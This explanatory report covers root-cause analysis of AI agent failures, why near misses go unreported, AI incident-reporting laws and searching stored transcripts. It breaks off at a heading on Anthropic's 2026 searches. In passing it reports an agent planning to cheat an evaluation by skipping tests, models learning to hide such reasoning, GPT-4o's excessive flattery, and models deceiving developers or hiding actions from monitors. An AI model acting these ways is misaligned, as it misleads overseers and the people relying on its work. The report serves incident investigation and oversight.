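# Root-cause analysis of AI failures: unreported near misses, hindsight bias and mistaken causes

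## How an AI failure is investigated after the fact

Root-cause analysis is the work of finding out what went wrong, why it happened and what to change. Aviation, medicine and spaceflight have used it for decades, and software companies adopted much of the method to investigate outages. Organisations that build or run AI systems now apply it to those systems' failures, particularly the failures of agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. They usually write a postmortem, an account of the failure, its causes and the planned changes. Finding someone to punish is a separate job, and NASA (2006), in its rules on mishaps, forbids using a safety investigation to justify disciplinary action.

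### The basic terms

Suppose a software firm lets a coding agent work on its database. An engineer asks the agent to clear out old test tables. One table has a name ending in "test" because someone created it during a trial two years ago, but it now holds a customer's live orders. The agent logs in with the engineer's credentials, which permit deletion anywhere, and issues a command to delete the table. The database program on this machine requires confirmation before any deletion, because a colleague once switched that setting on for her own convenience. The run pauses, and the engineer glances at the screen, recognises the table and cancels the deletion.

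If the orders had been lost, this would have been an incident, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Since they survived, it was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a late safeguard (here, some of both). Usage varies. NASA uses the term "close call" for an event that causes at most first-aid injuries and under $1,000 of damage but has the potential for something worse. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that their public catalogue counts "near harm" events as incidents, including Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Reporting laws distinguish incidents from near misses in still other ways.

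The number of cases investigators can learn from depends on whether they count only events that caused harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of events involving agents. A generative system acted in 336 of them, and only 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm.

The proximate cause is the last event or condition in the chain before the failure, which in the example is the delete command. A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, such as the misleading name, the vague request or the unrestricted credentials. A root cause is a contributing factor judged basic enough that removing it would prevent a recurrence. The firm might pick its habit of lending engineers' credentials to agents, while someone else might pick the lack of a list showing which tables hold live data.

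Each of these choices rests on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. Two examples are "with read-only credentials, the database would have refused the command" and "with the confirmation setting off, the orders would have gone". The second event counts as a near miss only because of that statement. Nobody observed either outcome, so both statements need some support beyond sounding right.

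### From detection to a checked fix

Investigators used this order of work before it was applied to AI. NASA (2000) told its investigators to secure the evidence, take witness statements, build a timeline from the last event, and then choose their analytical tools and determine causes. NASA's 2006 rules added a corrective action plan that someone must approve, implement, monitor and close. Both documents are old, and NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) describes a much later version as nearly finished. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a comparable sequence of collection, preservation, analysis and reporting for AI systems. In full, the work has eight stages.

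| Stage | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alerts, complaints, chance observations | An event that someone thinks worth a look |
| Report | What the witness or monitor saw | A dated record with a person responsible for it |
| Preservation | The record and a list of the systems involved | Frozen copies of logs, settings and version numbers |
| Timeline | Frozen copies and witness statements | A sequence of events with its gaps marked |
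| Candidate causes | The timeline | A list of possible contributing factors |
| Test of the causes | The list, and some way to rerun or compare | The factors that the evidence supports, and how strongly |
| Corrective action | The supported factors | A change, with an owner and a date |
| Check | The change and the original failure | Evidence that the failure has stopped or become rarer, or a reopened case |

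The typical error in detection is to assume that a system is healthy because its monitors have raised no alert. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. No monitor would have flagged the near-deletion, because an authorised user cancelling a command looks like ordinary work.

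Reports go wrong when reporters write down a diagnosis instead of an observation. "The agent hallucinated a test table" is a diagnosis, and it is false in the example because the table really did have that name. Under the European Commission's template for serious incidents, reporters initially describe only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes to the final report. Sidhu and colleagues see a drawback to this approach, since open-ended questions with little guidance may produce reports that are of no use to investigators.

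Investigators can lose evidence if they delay preserving it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how quickly it vanishes. The memory of the chips running the model comes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The context window, meaning the whole text the model received as input at a given step, comes next and usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. Logs and document stores last longer, and the model's weights (its trained parameters) and training data last longest. The model's developer usually holds the durable evidence, while the party that suffers the failure holds the short-lived evidence, if anyone recorded it.

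In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. The program removes log files older than 24 hours and keeps no lasting copy of the context window. An engineer who cancelled the deletion on Friday and mentioned it on Monday could well find the logs gone. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for a default period, and for longer when an investigation needs them. They noted that Anthropic then kept such data for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

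Timelines usually start too late. One that starts with the engineer's request leaves out the naming of the table two years earlier and the colleague who changed the confirmation setting. Sometimes nobody can find the start. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process.

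Next comes the list of candidates, and the error here is to stop at the first one that fits. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes this in language models that serve as analysts: as the logs grow longer, the models tend to settle on a plausible-looking failure before they have explored the rest of the evidence. A prompt to look in several places helps. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

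- system factors, such as training data, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools;
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a malicious web page;
- cognitive errors, by which they mean observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out, with no claim about a human-like mind.

The list for the near-deletion has entries in at least the second and third groups. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, would extend the list further. It uses aviation as its model because aviation investigators almost always trace the organisational decisions behind a technical failure, including those about maintenance schedules and training. Formal methods for building the list, such as fault trees, have the same purpose.

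Each factor on the list is only a suspected cause. To test it, investigators recreate the situation as closely as possible, change only that factor, and check whether the failure still occurs. Where that is impossible, they compare cases with and without the factor. Their most common mistake is to skip this stage and treat a factor that was merely present as a cause. For example, if the developer had updated the agent's model a week before the near-deletion, the update would look suspicious, but the old model might have issued the same command given the same request and credentials.

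Corrective action tends to address the last step before the failure. The firm could add "never delete customer tables" to the agent's instructions, but that wouldn't help here because nothing marked the table as a customer's. Taking away the credentials would block this deletion and many others. Spaceflight provides a real example of fixing a problem without explaining it. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights before its troubled crewed mission. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said the earlier investigations had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause" and had either applied a fix or accepted an unexplained anomaly, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.

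The last step is to check that the change works, and the usual mistake is to close the investigation on the day it goes live. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers define regression packs, which are fixed sets of test cases that staff rerun on each new release under identical conditions, and store the tool versions, configurations and random seeds with them. The near-deletion would become one of these test cases, using a copy of the database with a deliberately misnamed table.

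### What differs from ordinary software

A programmer investigating an ordinary crash can usually give the program the same input, watch it crash again and find the faulty line. Each of those steps may fail with an AI system.

An AI agent can behave differently when given the same input. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks. They attribute such variation to the model sampling its output partly at random, the context window differing subtly between runs as memory files change, and outside services returning different responses. Even after fixing every variable under their control, they could not make the agent behave identically twice. Suppose the coding agent would issue the delete command in one run out of ten. There would be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that the command did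 not appear in any of five reruns, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the fault was gone.

An AI failure can also happen without anything breaking. In the example, the credentials and the database worked, and the agent acted on a reasonable interpretation of its request. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want investigators to consider that a model may have caused the harm while working as built and not under attack.

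Even when the model is at fault, investigators can't trace the failure to a line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Ezell and colleagues cite the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Some techniques can trace a behaviour back to particular training examples, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators rather than proof, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

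The model may also have changed since the failure. A developer can update or retire it without notice, and an outside investigator then tests something other than what failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which an AI financial adviser steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer, who holds the model's weights and training data, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the adviser has only logs and settings and reaches medium confidence. A regulator who sees only outputs, and learns that the developer has already updated the model, reaches low confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration and stored data that produced it.

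Agents leave transcripts, which seem to give investigators an advantage. A transcript is a stored record of a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and actions in one run. Gruber and Hilgert judged transcripts the richest single source of evidence in OpenClaw, where they pair each tool call with its arguments and result. An examiner can therefore often trace an action back to a user's message, a stored memory or a scheduled task. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models generate before they answer or act can also be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote out in its reasoning a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping software tests.

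An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers of leading models often release only a summary of it, and Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations where models frequently failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Ezell and colleagues report from OpenAI's research that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even less reliable. It is new text, generated from whatever part of the transcript the agent receives, and investigators have no guarantee that it describes the computation that led to the command. They can add it to their list of candidate explanations and test it like the others.

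### The dispute over "root cause"

Some of the best-known writers on accidents reject the term "root cause". The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems have so many layers of defence that a disaster takes several small failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient. He therefore calls it "fundamentally wrong" to single out one as the root cause, and he thinks doing so reflects a social need for blame more than any technical understanding. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, reaches a similar position in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures to keep a whole system within safe limits, and observes that an analyst who works backwards along a chain of events has to stop somewhere, and may simply stop at the first event that is familiar or has an obvious remedy.

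Software engineers have taken up the argument. *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) adds that the people who built the failed system have a motive to oversimplify, because they find the subject uncomfortable and want the investigation over. Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Telling the wrong story* and related blog posts, quotes the US telecoms regulator, which attributed AT&T's February 2024 network outage to eight factors, from a configuration error to missing peer review. He finds even this list inadequate. Where a report says that staff ignored procedure or misjudged a risk, he wants to know why the judgement made sense to them at the time.

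Cook seems right that no single factor can be singled out as the cause. If every factor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the event, so the counterfactual test cannot distinguish between them. But some factors are more worth removing than others. Restricting the credentials protects the whole database, whereas renaming the table protects only that table. Cook argues that an identical accident is already very unlikely because the mix of hidden flaws keeps changing, and that remedies aimed at the last accident therefore mostly add complexity. The premise that an accident is unlikely to repeat is weaker for AI than for a hospital because, as Paeth and colleagues observe, one unchanging AI system can harm many different people in nearly the same way.

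Many investigators still use the term "root cause" but no longer assume that a failure has only one. NASA's 2000 guidelines refer to "dominant and contributing root causes", and its Starliner report listed three. Research on agents sometimes uses the term much more narrowly. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* defines the root cause as the first point at which a run departs from a correct one. This definition is useful for deciding which component to repair, but in the example it would identify the moment when the agent mistook the table for a test table and omit the credentials.

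From here on, "root cause" keeps the broader meaning given earlier. Investigators judge which contributing factors are root causes, and they can be wrong. An event can have several root causes. In the example, the shared credentials would probably qualify, and the missing list of live tables might too. The table's name would not, because another misnamed table would cause the same problem.

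## Why near misses go unreported

Only the engineer who cancelled the near-deletion in the earlier example would probably ever know about it. The customer lost nothing, so has no reason to complain, and the engineer still has test tables to clear. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an AI harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Near misses must pass the same filters, usually with less evidence and less public interest. If an event had a 70% chance of passing each filter, independently of the others, it would reach the database about 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

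### Where near misses drop out

Many near misses leave no damage to find. Industries with mature safety practices therefore build near-miss monitoring into their detection systems, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A company that keeps transcripts can later search them for dangerous actions that nobody noticed, but someone has to decide to do the search.

People who notice a near miss may not think it worth reporting. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) examined a Dutch chemical plant whose 200 employees had used a near-miss reporting system for about seven years. The system guaranteed freedom from punishment and received about two reports a day. Yet very few of the 50 reports the researchers read described an operator's own mistakes. The researchers then asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries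 for 15 working days, filling in a form whenever they recovered from their own error. Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part and recorded 33 recoveries, only three of which they would have reported to the plant's system.

The operators gave reasons in 25 of the other cases. They wrote, for example, that the event held no lessons, that it did not belong in the system, that they had corrected the mistake themselves, or that it had no consequences. Nobody mentioned fear or shame, although some managers had expected operators to do so. On average, the operators judged that these errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the events that staff normally reported. The sample is small, and an operator too ashamed to report an error might also leave it out of a diary. Still, the result suggests that removing the threat of punishment is not enough, because these operators had a guarantee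 against punishment and would still have left about nine in ten recoveries unreported.

Elsewhere, fear seems to matter a lot. Van der Schaaf and Kanse sorted the reasons for not reporting in earlier research into four groups: fear of discipline or embarrassment, a belief that management will do nothing, acceptance of incidents as part of the job, and lack of time. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and dams, and cited research in which people feared reprisals even when they could report anonymously. That fear is reasonable in a small team, where colleagues can often work out who was on duty. The engineer in the example has another reason to keep quiet, since an honest report would have to mention a vague request and credentials that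 let the agent delete anything.

Some AI developers give users no channel for reporting harm, according to Wei and Heim, and the existing forms do not always capture what happened. People also tend to complain to the nearest company in the supply chain. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users do the same, they will usually report problems to the company that runs the application, and the developer of the underlying model may never hear of them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls on organisations that deploy AI to create low-effort reporting channels, protect people who escalate a concern, and set up a routine for turning reports into new tests, interface changes and guidance for operators.

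### Near misses counted as successes

A near miss can also leave people feeling safer than before. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures because they evaluate near misses as successes. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance averted failure. Both groups gave the manager credit for luck, with similar ratings after a near miss and after a success. Only failure produced significantly different ratings.

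Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies looked at how near misses affect people's later decisions. In a computer exercise with payoffs, students entered a vehicle's daily operations and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also received a paragraph about near misses. This information led people to choose the riskier alternative.

People with near-miss information felt less at risk, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore concluded that the participants' behavior did not fit well with one possible defense of it, that each survival is a little evidence of safety. The two researchers speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association and the probability estimate from applying rules.

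That defence leaves out the coding agent's wrongful command, which can be strong evidence that the set-up is dangerous even when somebody stops it. Suppose the firm thinks it equally likely that its set-up is sound, with a wrongful deletion command in one task out of 1,000, or dangerous, with one in 50, and that somebody happens to stop half of these commands. If the firm notes only that a task ended without loss of data, the probability that the set-up is dangerous falls from 50% to 49.8%, because nearly all tasks end that way under either assumption. If the firm notes that the agent issued a wrongful command and somebody stopped it, the probability rises to 95%, because such an event is 20 times as likely if the set-up is dangerous.

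The way people describe a near miss also affects what others learn from it. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace health specialists, explains that these researchers call a near miss "resilient" if somebody did a good job of preventing the accident and "vulnerable" if luck prevented it. Hearing about a resilient near miss makes people take substantially fewer precautions. An account that stresses luck avoids this effect, but its audience takes only about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss at all. It is therefore riskier to describe the near-deletion as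 "The confirmation step caught it" than as "A colleague happened to have switched on confirmation", because the first description is more likely to reassure people, although both are true.

Near misses preceded the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam insulation had come loose on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and then a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia's wing. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that Columbia flew during a period of low near-miss reporting at NASA. The agency had catalogued and used near misses better when its leaders placed more emphasis on safety and the importance of its projects.

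### How much goes unreported

Nobody can count near misses that no one noticed or wrote down. Harms are easier to count because inspectors can find them independently and then check whether the organisation knew about them. The largest gap between harms found and harms known appears in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog. Physicians had already identified 302 harmful events among patients who left hospital in October 2008 and had Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older people. The inspectors asked the hospitals whether each event appeared in any of their reporting systems, and 189 hospitals answered about 293 of the events.

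All of those hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the events (14%), including two of the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death. Hospital administrators thought that staff had not recognised 62% of all the events as reportable, for instance because they saw no error or expected the harm as a side effect. Another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

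Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are a frequent subject of hospital safety campaigns. They had reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, which are also a common source of harm. Managers at the 34 hospitals that the inspectors interviewed wanted staff to report everything, but none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. People seem to report what they have learned to recognise. Few workplaces have taught staff to recognise a type of event in which an AI agent tries to delete live data and a person stops it.

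Thirteen years later, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals captured a larger share of harms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* puts the sample at 299 harms among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Some of the apparent improvement may come from a change in method, because the inspectors this time also counted harms that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems. Hospitals still often defined harm narrowly, and they investigated few of the events they captured.

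Reports to outside bodies also omit some clearly serious events. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events*, nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among Medicare residents.

Aviation is much better at reporting at least one type of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. A bird strike is also easier to notice and classify than an infection that appears after a patient has gone home.

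All these figures concern events that happened to a patient or an aircraft. Near misses are probably reported even less often. Van der Schaaf and Kanse cite a 2002 study in which health professionals were more likely to report an event if it had harmed a patient, while near misses tended to go unreported.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Proposals for reporting AI near misses are often modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers voluntarily report unsafe events to it, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers the reports, but it handed the job of running the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and cannot fine anyone.

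NASA removes identifying details from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA may not use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. FAA policy also gives pilots a personal incentive to report, because a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, though the violation may still go on record. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Van der Schaaf and Kanse list five conditions for a reporting culture from the psychologist James Reason: protection from discipline, confidentiality, separation of the collecting agency from the regulator, useful feedback and ease of reporting. ASRS's rules meet the first three, and its staff regularly publish feedback on hazards. The system has received over two million reports since 1975, as Wei and Heim note, which is roughly 40,000 a year.

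Even so, nobody can use the number of reports to tell how often a hazard occurs, because volunteers choose what to report. Ten of the hospital administrators in the HHS Office of Inspector General's 2012 study described the same difficulty with their own data, because an increase could mean either more events or better reporting. Confidentiality also limits follow-up, since investigators cannot ask the reporter another question once NASA has removed the name.

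The arrangement does not work everywhere. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI in 2023. Existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which come too late to prevent the incidents they describe. Shrishak wants developers, designers and deployers of AI to have incentives to share their near misses, including how someone prevented a serious incident. The reports would be voluntary and confidential and would not lead to punishment, as in aviation.

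Wei and Heim are unsure that the aviation model would transfer to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose technical details that others would need in order to learn from a failure. Harms from general-purpose AI arise in many industries, so a single scheme would have to deal with far more kinds of reporter. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. It also works very closely with the aviation industry, and a similar relationship with AI companies might let them capture their regulator. Anonymity may also be harder to provide, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a detailed account of an agent's behaviour could identify the developer without naming it.

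A single company could still run a confidential channel, where the first two obstacles mostly don't apply. But employees would need to believe that the people who receive their reports have no say over their careers, which is harder to arrange in a firm of 50 people than in a federal agency.

### What AI laws require

Laws can motivate reporting where goodwill fails, but the main AI laws focus on harm that has already occurred. The table shows the reporting thresholds in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as described by Sidhu and colleagues.

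| Law | Events that trigger a report | Is a near miss reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights obligations; or serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model's deception of its developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only under the deception clause |
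| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same events as in California | Only under the deception clause |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Wei and Heim point out that companies may send an incomplete first report and add the results of their investigation later.

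Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, including systems used in areas such as hiring. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The reporting duty depends on a system counting as high-risk, so in practice it is presumably delayed too.

The Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents if their models pose "systemic risk". *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts this requirement into practice, and that its signatories commit to incident reporting as part of managing systemic risks. This requirement, too, covers only serious incidents, so a dangerous action that somebody stopped in time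 would generally not qualify.

In California, frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, have 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority. The clause on unauthorised access would not apply if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, however much danger the theft created. The deception clause does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. A model that hid its actions from a monitor might therefore qualify before it hurt anyone, but only if the developer noticed and concluded that the behaviour showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

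New York's legislators originally tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. When they adopted California's definition, they included a few events that cause no harm.

The firm in the example would have nothing to report under any of these laws. It is not a frontier developer. A coding agent that tidies a database is unlikely to count as high-risk, and no orders were lost.

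Most other countries require even less. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea, and China's concerns "illegal content". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

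### The case for and against a mandate

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), which Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity to argue that no single kind of reporting is adequate alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Dixon and Frase therefore propose requiring organisations to report certain incidents to an independent body, letting individuals and groups report others voluntarily, and giving the public a channel too. Their 2025 follow-up on mandatory reporting, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, uses "AI incident" to cover near misses as well as harms.

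*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* mentions two precedents for studying near misses. International aviation rules require governments to investigate near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management.

Reporting mandates may also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty to report discouraged careless practices. The study covers breaches, though, which are much easier to define than near misses.

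Opponents of a broad mandate can object that it would produce too many reports. If a firm's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and someone stops a harmful action in one of every 1,000, the firm would owe 3,650 reports a year. That is nearly a tenth of what ASRS receives in an average year from all of US aviation, and someone would have to read them. Wei and Heim warn that a very low threshold can swamp a reporting system, and the hospitals in the 2025 study could not, or chose not to, investigate most of the harms they already knew about. Similarly, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response or correction.

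A mandate also leads to disputes about what must be reported, because a company that wants to avoid a report can nearly always argue that the event could not have caused harm. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded when the US road safety regulator asked for documents about safety defects under unclear rules. Manufacturers denied that the problems were defects or were related to safety, including one that later recalled vehicles over those same issues.

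The strongest argument against mandatory reporting may be that it makes people less candid. Regulators use mandatory reports to hold companies to account, but people write frank reports when they expect no punishment. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both accountability and candour. In the industries they reviewed, reporting is generally mandatory for severe harm and usually voluntary for near misses. The consensus in the literature is that people should not suffer for reporting their own near misses.

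A possible compromise is to require reports of a short list of observable events, such as an agent using permissions that nobody granted it or an outsider gaining access to a model's weights, and to offer a confidential voluntary channel for everything else. The hospital findings suggest that a duty to report "anything that could have caused harm" would achieve little, because those hospitals already had similarly broad instructions and staff ignored most events. Staff did report falls, which they had learned to recognise. A short list would also lead to fewer disputes about what to report and fewer reports to read.

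### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

People who collect near misses assume that these events resemble accidents closely enough to help explain them. The assumption goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the number of no-injury accidents would reduce major injuries in proportion.

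Later figures vary widely. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and under 1% caused major harm. That is fewer than five harmless incidents for each harmful one, but they also mention an estimate as high as 300. Reporting habits alone can produce such differences. If staff report every injury but only one near miss in ten, a true ratio of 300 to 1 will appear in the records as 30 to 1.

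Heinrich's best-known critic, the safety consultant Fred Manuele, could not find the original data behind the ratio. He also pointed out that Heinrich was writing about similar accidents that happened to the same person, a qualification that many users had dropped. Without it, the ratio combines events that have little in common. This is dangerous because measures that stop people from slipping on stairs don't prevent explosions. In 2005, an overfilled tower of fuel led to an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that it had the risk of fires and explosions under control.

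Even a correct ratio of 300 harmless events to every disaster wouldn't prove that the two have the same causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (the co-author of the diary study) tested this more directly in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), using reports from British railways. They compared the causes of events that ended in injury, in damage or in a near miss, and found significantly different proportions for only three of 21 types of cause. This supports the idea of shared causes, but the evidence comes from one industry and from events that somebody had chosen to report.

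For AI the answer probably depends on the type of failure. The near-deletion and the loss of the orders would have had nearly the same contributing factors, differing only in the confirmation setting, so investigating the near miss would uncover nearly everything that investigating the accident could. But a company would learn little about whether an agent might deceive its monitors from a thousand cases in which users caught the agent's arithmetic errors. It could halve its total of near misses by fixing the arithmetic and be no safer against deception. It would do better to count each type separately, and to treat a near miss as seriously as an accident when only chance separated the two.

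## Searching stored records for events nobody reported

An organisation that keeps its agents' transcripts can search them for incidents and near misses without waiting for a report. The transcript of the near-deletion would contain the delete command and the engineer's cancellation, so a search for commands that users cancelled would find it even if the engineer never mentioned it. The number of transcripts can make this difficult. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a search through about 481 million transcripts in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A person who spent one minute on each and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about 4,450 years to read them.

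Searchers work in stages. A simple filter first scans every transcript for text a computer can match quickly, such as a delete command or a web address. A slower reviewer, usually a language model with instructions on what counts as an incident, then reads whatever the filter flags. Finally, people read what the reviewer passes on and decide what happened. Live services often have similar layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower ones re-examine the flagged exchanges, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the fast classifiers cannot detect.

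### Why most flags are false

Recall and the false discovery rate measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of true events that the search catches, and the false discovery rate is the share of its flags that turn out to be harmless. Recall is not enough by itself, because a filter that flagged every transcript would have perfect recall without narrowing the search.

Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and 100 of them contain a dangerous action. Its filter catches 90% of the dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 dangerous transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A second reviewer with the same accuracy then reads only the flagged transcripts.

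| | Dangerous transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 100 | 999,900 | |
| After the filter | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |
| After the second review | 81 | 100 | 55% |

People now have 181 transcripts to read instead of a million, and more than half of them are harmless. If only ten of the million transcripts had been dangerous, the final list would contain about eight dangerous transcripts and 100 harmless ones, even with both stages just as accurate.

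The first filter should be loose, because nobody reviews the transcripts it doesn't flag. The ten events it missed in the example will not be found, while a false flag only requires a second reading. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the filter's.

Human reviewers can also dismiss real events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flaws in some of the company's training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. In some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers who have just read many false flags may well dismiss a real one too quickly.

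### Anthropic's searches in 2026

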